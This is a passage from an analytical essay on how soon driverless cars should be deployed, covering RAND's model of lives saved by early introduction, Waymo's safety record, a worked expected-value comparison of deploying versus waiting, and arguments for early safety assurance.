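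More safety evidence can't remove every objection. In September 2026, Minneapolis was considering a requirement for a paid "safety monitor" in every driverless car (Rogelberg, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to Mill City Hall's *Waymo, Big Tech and Democracy* (2026), the city council passed the ordinance by 7 votes to 6 on 1 October. The mayor vetoed it the next day, and the veto stood. Supporters wanted to protect the incomes of ride-hailing drivers, which driverless cars would threaten however safe they were.

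Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026) that the main obstacle to adopting driverless cars is public trust, which strong safety data have not increased because people compare the cars with an idealised version of their own driving. The essay's main example is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, but some stopped because they were sending remote staff requests for confirmation faster than the staff could answer. The stopped cars made the news although nobody was hurt, while the deaths of about 115 Americans on an average day in crashes with human drivers mostly go unreported.

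Slotkin is right that the two get very different attention. But people had a practical reason to object to the stopped cars, since a car that stops safely can still block an ambulance. After Waymo's cars added to gridlock on the Fourth of July, San Francisco's mayor asked California for tighter rules during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Waymo could answer that complaint with evidence about how its fleet performs when hundreds of cars need help at once, which its injury rate doesn't show.

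### RAND's case against waiting

The best-known estimate of the harm caused by delay comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) describes a model that compares annual road deaths with and without automated vehicles. The user chooses how fast people adopt the cars, how safe the cars are at first and how quickly they improve. Other inputs include the growth in driving, improvements in ordinary cars and whether owners can upgrade the cars they already have. The model calculates the consequences of these assumptions but does not predict which will come true.

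In *The Enemy of Good*, their 2017 report, Kalra and Groves used the model to compare two policies. One lets people buy the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) says that they examined 500 scenarios and gives two as examples:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
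|---|---|---|
| First sold | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when first sold | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect by | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of American miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Cars that are 10% safer save few lives at first. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so if such cars had driven 1% of the miles that year, they would have saved about 37 lives. The difference of 520,000 lives arises mainly because an early start brings forward the years when most people travel in much safer cars. Waiting did not save more lives in the long term in any of the scenarios, and early introduction saved more in the short term in most of them.

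These results depend on the assumption that cars need wide use to improve quickly. Waiting could do about as well if developers made the cars much safer without selling them widely, but Kalra and Groves thought this implausible. The model also takes the cars' safety as given, whereas a regulator has to determine it. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a chosen level of safety.

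Critics thought it was premature to promise these benefits. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* quotes Harvey Rosenfield, founder of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, calling the claim that robot vehicles will dramatically reduce deaths and injuries "simply speculation". RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

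Kalra thought the right threshold for introducing the cars was probably somewhere between slightly better than people and nearly perfect. She did not recommend introducing them as soon as they were slightly better, because she feared that a backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

### What has happened since

In RAND's early scenario, consumers were buying driverless cars in 2020. Instead, Waymo opened a robotaxi service to the public that year. The experts in McKinsey's 2025 survey didn't expect even urban pilots of fully self-driving private cars until 2032. By September 2026 Waymo was operating in 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). It had about 4,000 cars the following month.

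Waymo's record weakens RAND's central assumption. Its cars already had an 80% lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers after 7.1 million driverless miles, far less driving than a mass market would produce. Even now they drive only about one in 15,000 of the miles that Americans travel. At least for injuries on city streets, a developer could make cars much safer without first selling them widely. Waymo needed public roads to do it, so its record doesn't show that laboratory testing would have been enough.

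Slow expansion looks more harmful given the same record, because each extra Waymo mile now prevents more harm than a mile in a car that is only 10% safer. When its cars were driving just over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented one crash with a serious injury about every eight days, or about 46 a year. The company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). If five times as much driving prevented five times as many crashes, postponing that growth by a year would mean about 180 more crashes with serious injuries.

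Slotkin's argument applies to cars with a record like this one. It gives much less support to a new company whose cars have hardly driven.

### What it is worth to know first

Suppose a new fleet would drive a billion miles a year, on roads where human drivers would cause 12 deaths over that distance. Engineers think there is a 75% chance that the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, which would save 2.4 lives a year. They see a 25% chance that it is 50% worse, which would cost 6 lives a year. Deploying it at once would save an average of

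0.75 × 2.4 − 0.25 × 6 = 0.3 lives a year.

If the company knew beforehand whether the fleet was safer, it would deploy the fleet only if the answer was yes, and would save an average of 0.75 × 2.4 = 1.8 lives a year. Knowing would therefore save an extra 1.5 lives a year, five times as many as deploying without knowing would save.

But finding out takes time, and the company could also find out by deploying the fleet and withdrawing it if it proves worse. Over ten years, the choices compare as follows:

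| Choice | Average lives saved over ten years |
|---|---|
| Deploy now and never withdraw | 3.0 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, deploy only if safer | 16.2 |
| Deploy now, learn the truth after a year, withdraw if worse | 16.5 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then deploy and withdraw after another year if worse | 14.7 |

Deploying and withdrawing does slightly better than waiting because the fleet saves an average of 0.3 lives during the year that the other company waits. This result depends on several assumptions.

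**A regulator can withdraw a dangerous fleet early only if its harm shows quickly.** After a year, the safer fleet would have caused about 9.6 deaths on average and the more dangerous one 18. Because actual death counts vary by chance, a regulator that withdrew the fleet at 14 deaths would keep the more dangerous fleet about 14% of the time and withdraw the safer one about 11% of the time.

The regulator can detect the danger much sooner by counting injury crashes. At the human rate Waymo uses, about 3.9 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have 39 in 10 million miles. The safer fleet would have about 31 and the more dangerous one 59, assuming injuries rise and fall with deaths. The fleet would cover that distance in four days, and the dangerous version would cause only about 0.06 extra deaths in that time. A fleet the size of Waymo's in spring 2026 would need almost three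 weeks. However, a rare fault can kill people without causing many injuries first, and then the regulator would have to wait for the deaths.

Deploying first saves more lives than waiting only if a dangerous fleet is almost certain to be withdrawn. Withdrawal could be difficult, because by the end of the first year a company may have bought thousands of cars and passengers may depend on them. If there is a 2.2% chance that a dangerous fleet stays on the road for all ten years, the advantage over waiting disappears. If the chance is 50%, deploying first would save about 9.8 lives, compared with 16.2 for waiting.

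The case for deploying now assumes that the company couldn't learn the same thing sooner by waiting. If simulations and track tests could settle the question in less than ten months, waiting would save more lives. If the company would learn nothing from them, waiting a year would result in an average of 1.8 more deaths.

Engineers may also be able to repair a dangerous fleet instead of withdrawing it. If they could make it 20% safer than human drivers as soon as they learned it was dangerous, waiting a year would save 21.6 lives over the ten years and deploying first would save 21.9. Both figures are well above those in the table, so a test that identifies what to fix is worth more than one that only shows the fleet should be withdrawn.

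### Where the disagreement lies

Two people can agree on this arithmetic and on the value of a life and still disagree about when to deploy. Someone who expects common kinds of harm, honest reporting and quick withdrawal should want an early launch, while someone who expects rare faults, hidden evidence and companies that resist withdrawing their systems should want more proof first.

The record so far supports parts of both views. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways shows that a company can stop a service before anyone is hurt. But Cruise left out the worst part when it described its crash, and Waymo's school-bus incidents continued after its fix.

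Launching with a small fleet avoids much of the conflict between assurance and early adoption. In a year or two, 100 cars can drive 10 million miles, which can reveal dangers that show up in ordinary injuries while exposing few people to a bad design. Waymo and Aurora both started small. But a small fleet is unlikely to reveal rare faults. If a fault kills someone once every 200 million miles, there is about a 95% chance that it will kill no one in 10 million miles. A good hazard analysis might find that fault before launch, so early deployment and early assurance help with different dangers.

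### Whether assurance can speed adoption

Bloomfield and Rushby respond to the complaint about delay by arguing that assurance can help innovation if engineers start it alongside the design. Engineers who find a missing claim can then change the plan while changes are still easy, and they can update the case a little at a time. Stricter reasoning also helps, they argue, because it saves engineers from adding unnecessary evidence "just in case".

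Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Assured Autonomy*, after three American workshops in 2019 and 2020. They say a lack of assurance can lengthen development, raise its cost, require more repairs after delivery and make insurance unaffordable or impossible to get. They also warn that overly strong assurance requirements may stifle innovation. These are the judgements of people who work on the problem, and the workshops did not measure either effect.

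Another argument for assurance is that it prevents shutdowns. Groves told Consumer Watchdog that if the public wasn't ready for deaths involving the first autonomous vehicles, the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years". In that case, an extra year of assurance would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of such a freeze by more than five percentage points, since the delay would sacrifice one year of benefits to avoid a possible loss of 20.

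Cruise's shutdown is the best evidence for this argument, but the crash wasn't the only cause. Cruise also wasn't open enough with regulators, and a better hazard analysis wouldn't have changed that. Waymo kept growing after the crash, and Tesla launched its own service less than two years later, so the industry didn't freeze. So far, the company that had the crash has suffered the most, which gives each company a reason to invest in assurance but makes a 20-year freeze look less likely.

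There is less evidence that early assurance shortens development. Aurora's quick validation of its Laredo route is encouraging but is only one case. Bloomfield and Rushby give reasons to expect savings, but no schedules from comparable projects. A proper test would follow similar projects that began their assurance cases at different stages, and record how often each team had to redesign and how long approval took.

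Some savings don't depend on the outcome of that test. The Knudsen memo proposes shared test sites and a common format for safety cases, so that a company could produce its evidence once for several agencies. It also proposes that systems meeting set performance thresholds qualify automatically for wider use. The thresholds would be hard to choose, but the case for sharing evidence is strong. In the billion-mile example, a test was worth waiting for because its result could change the decision to deploy. Repeating the same demonstration for a second agency takes time and usually reveals nothing that could change that decision.
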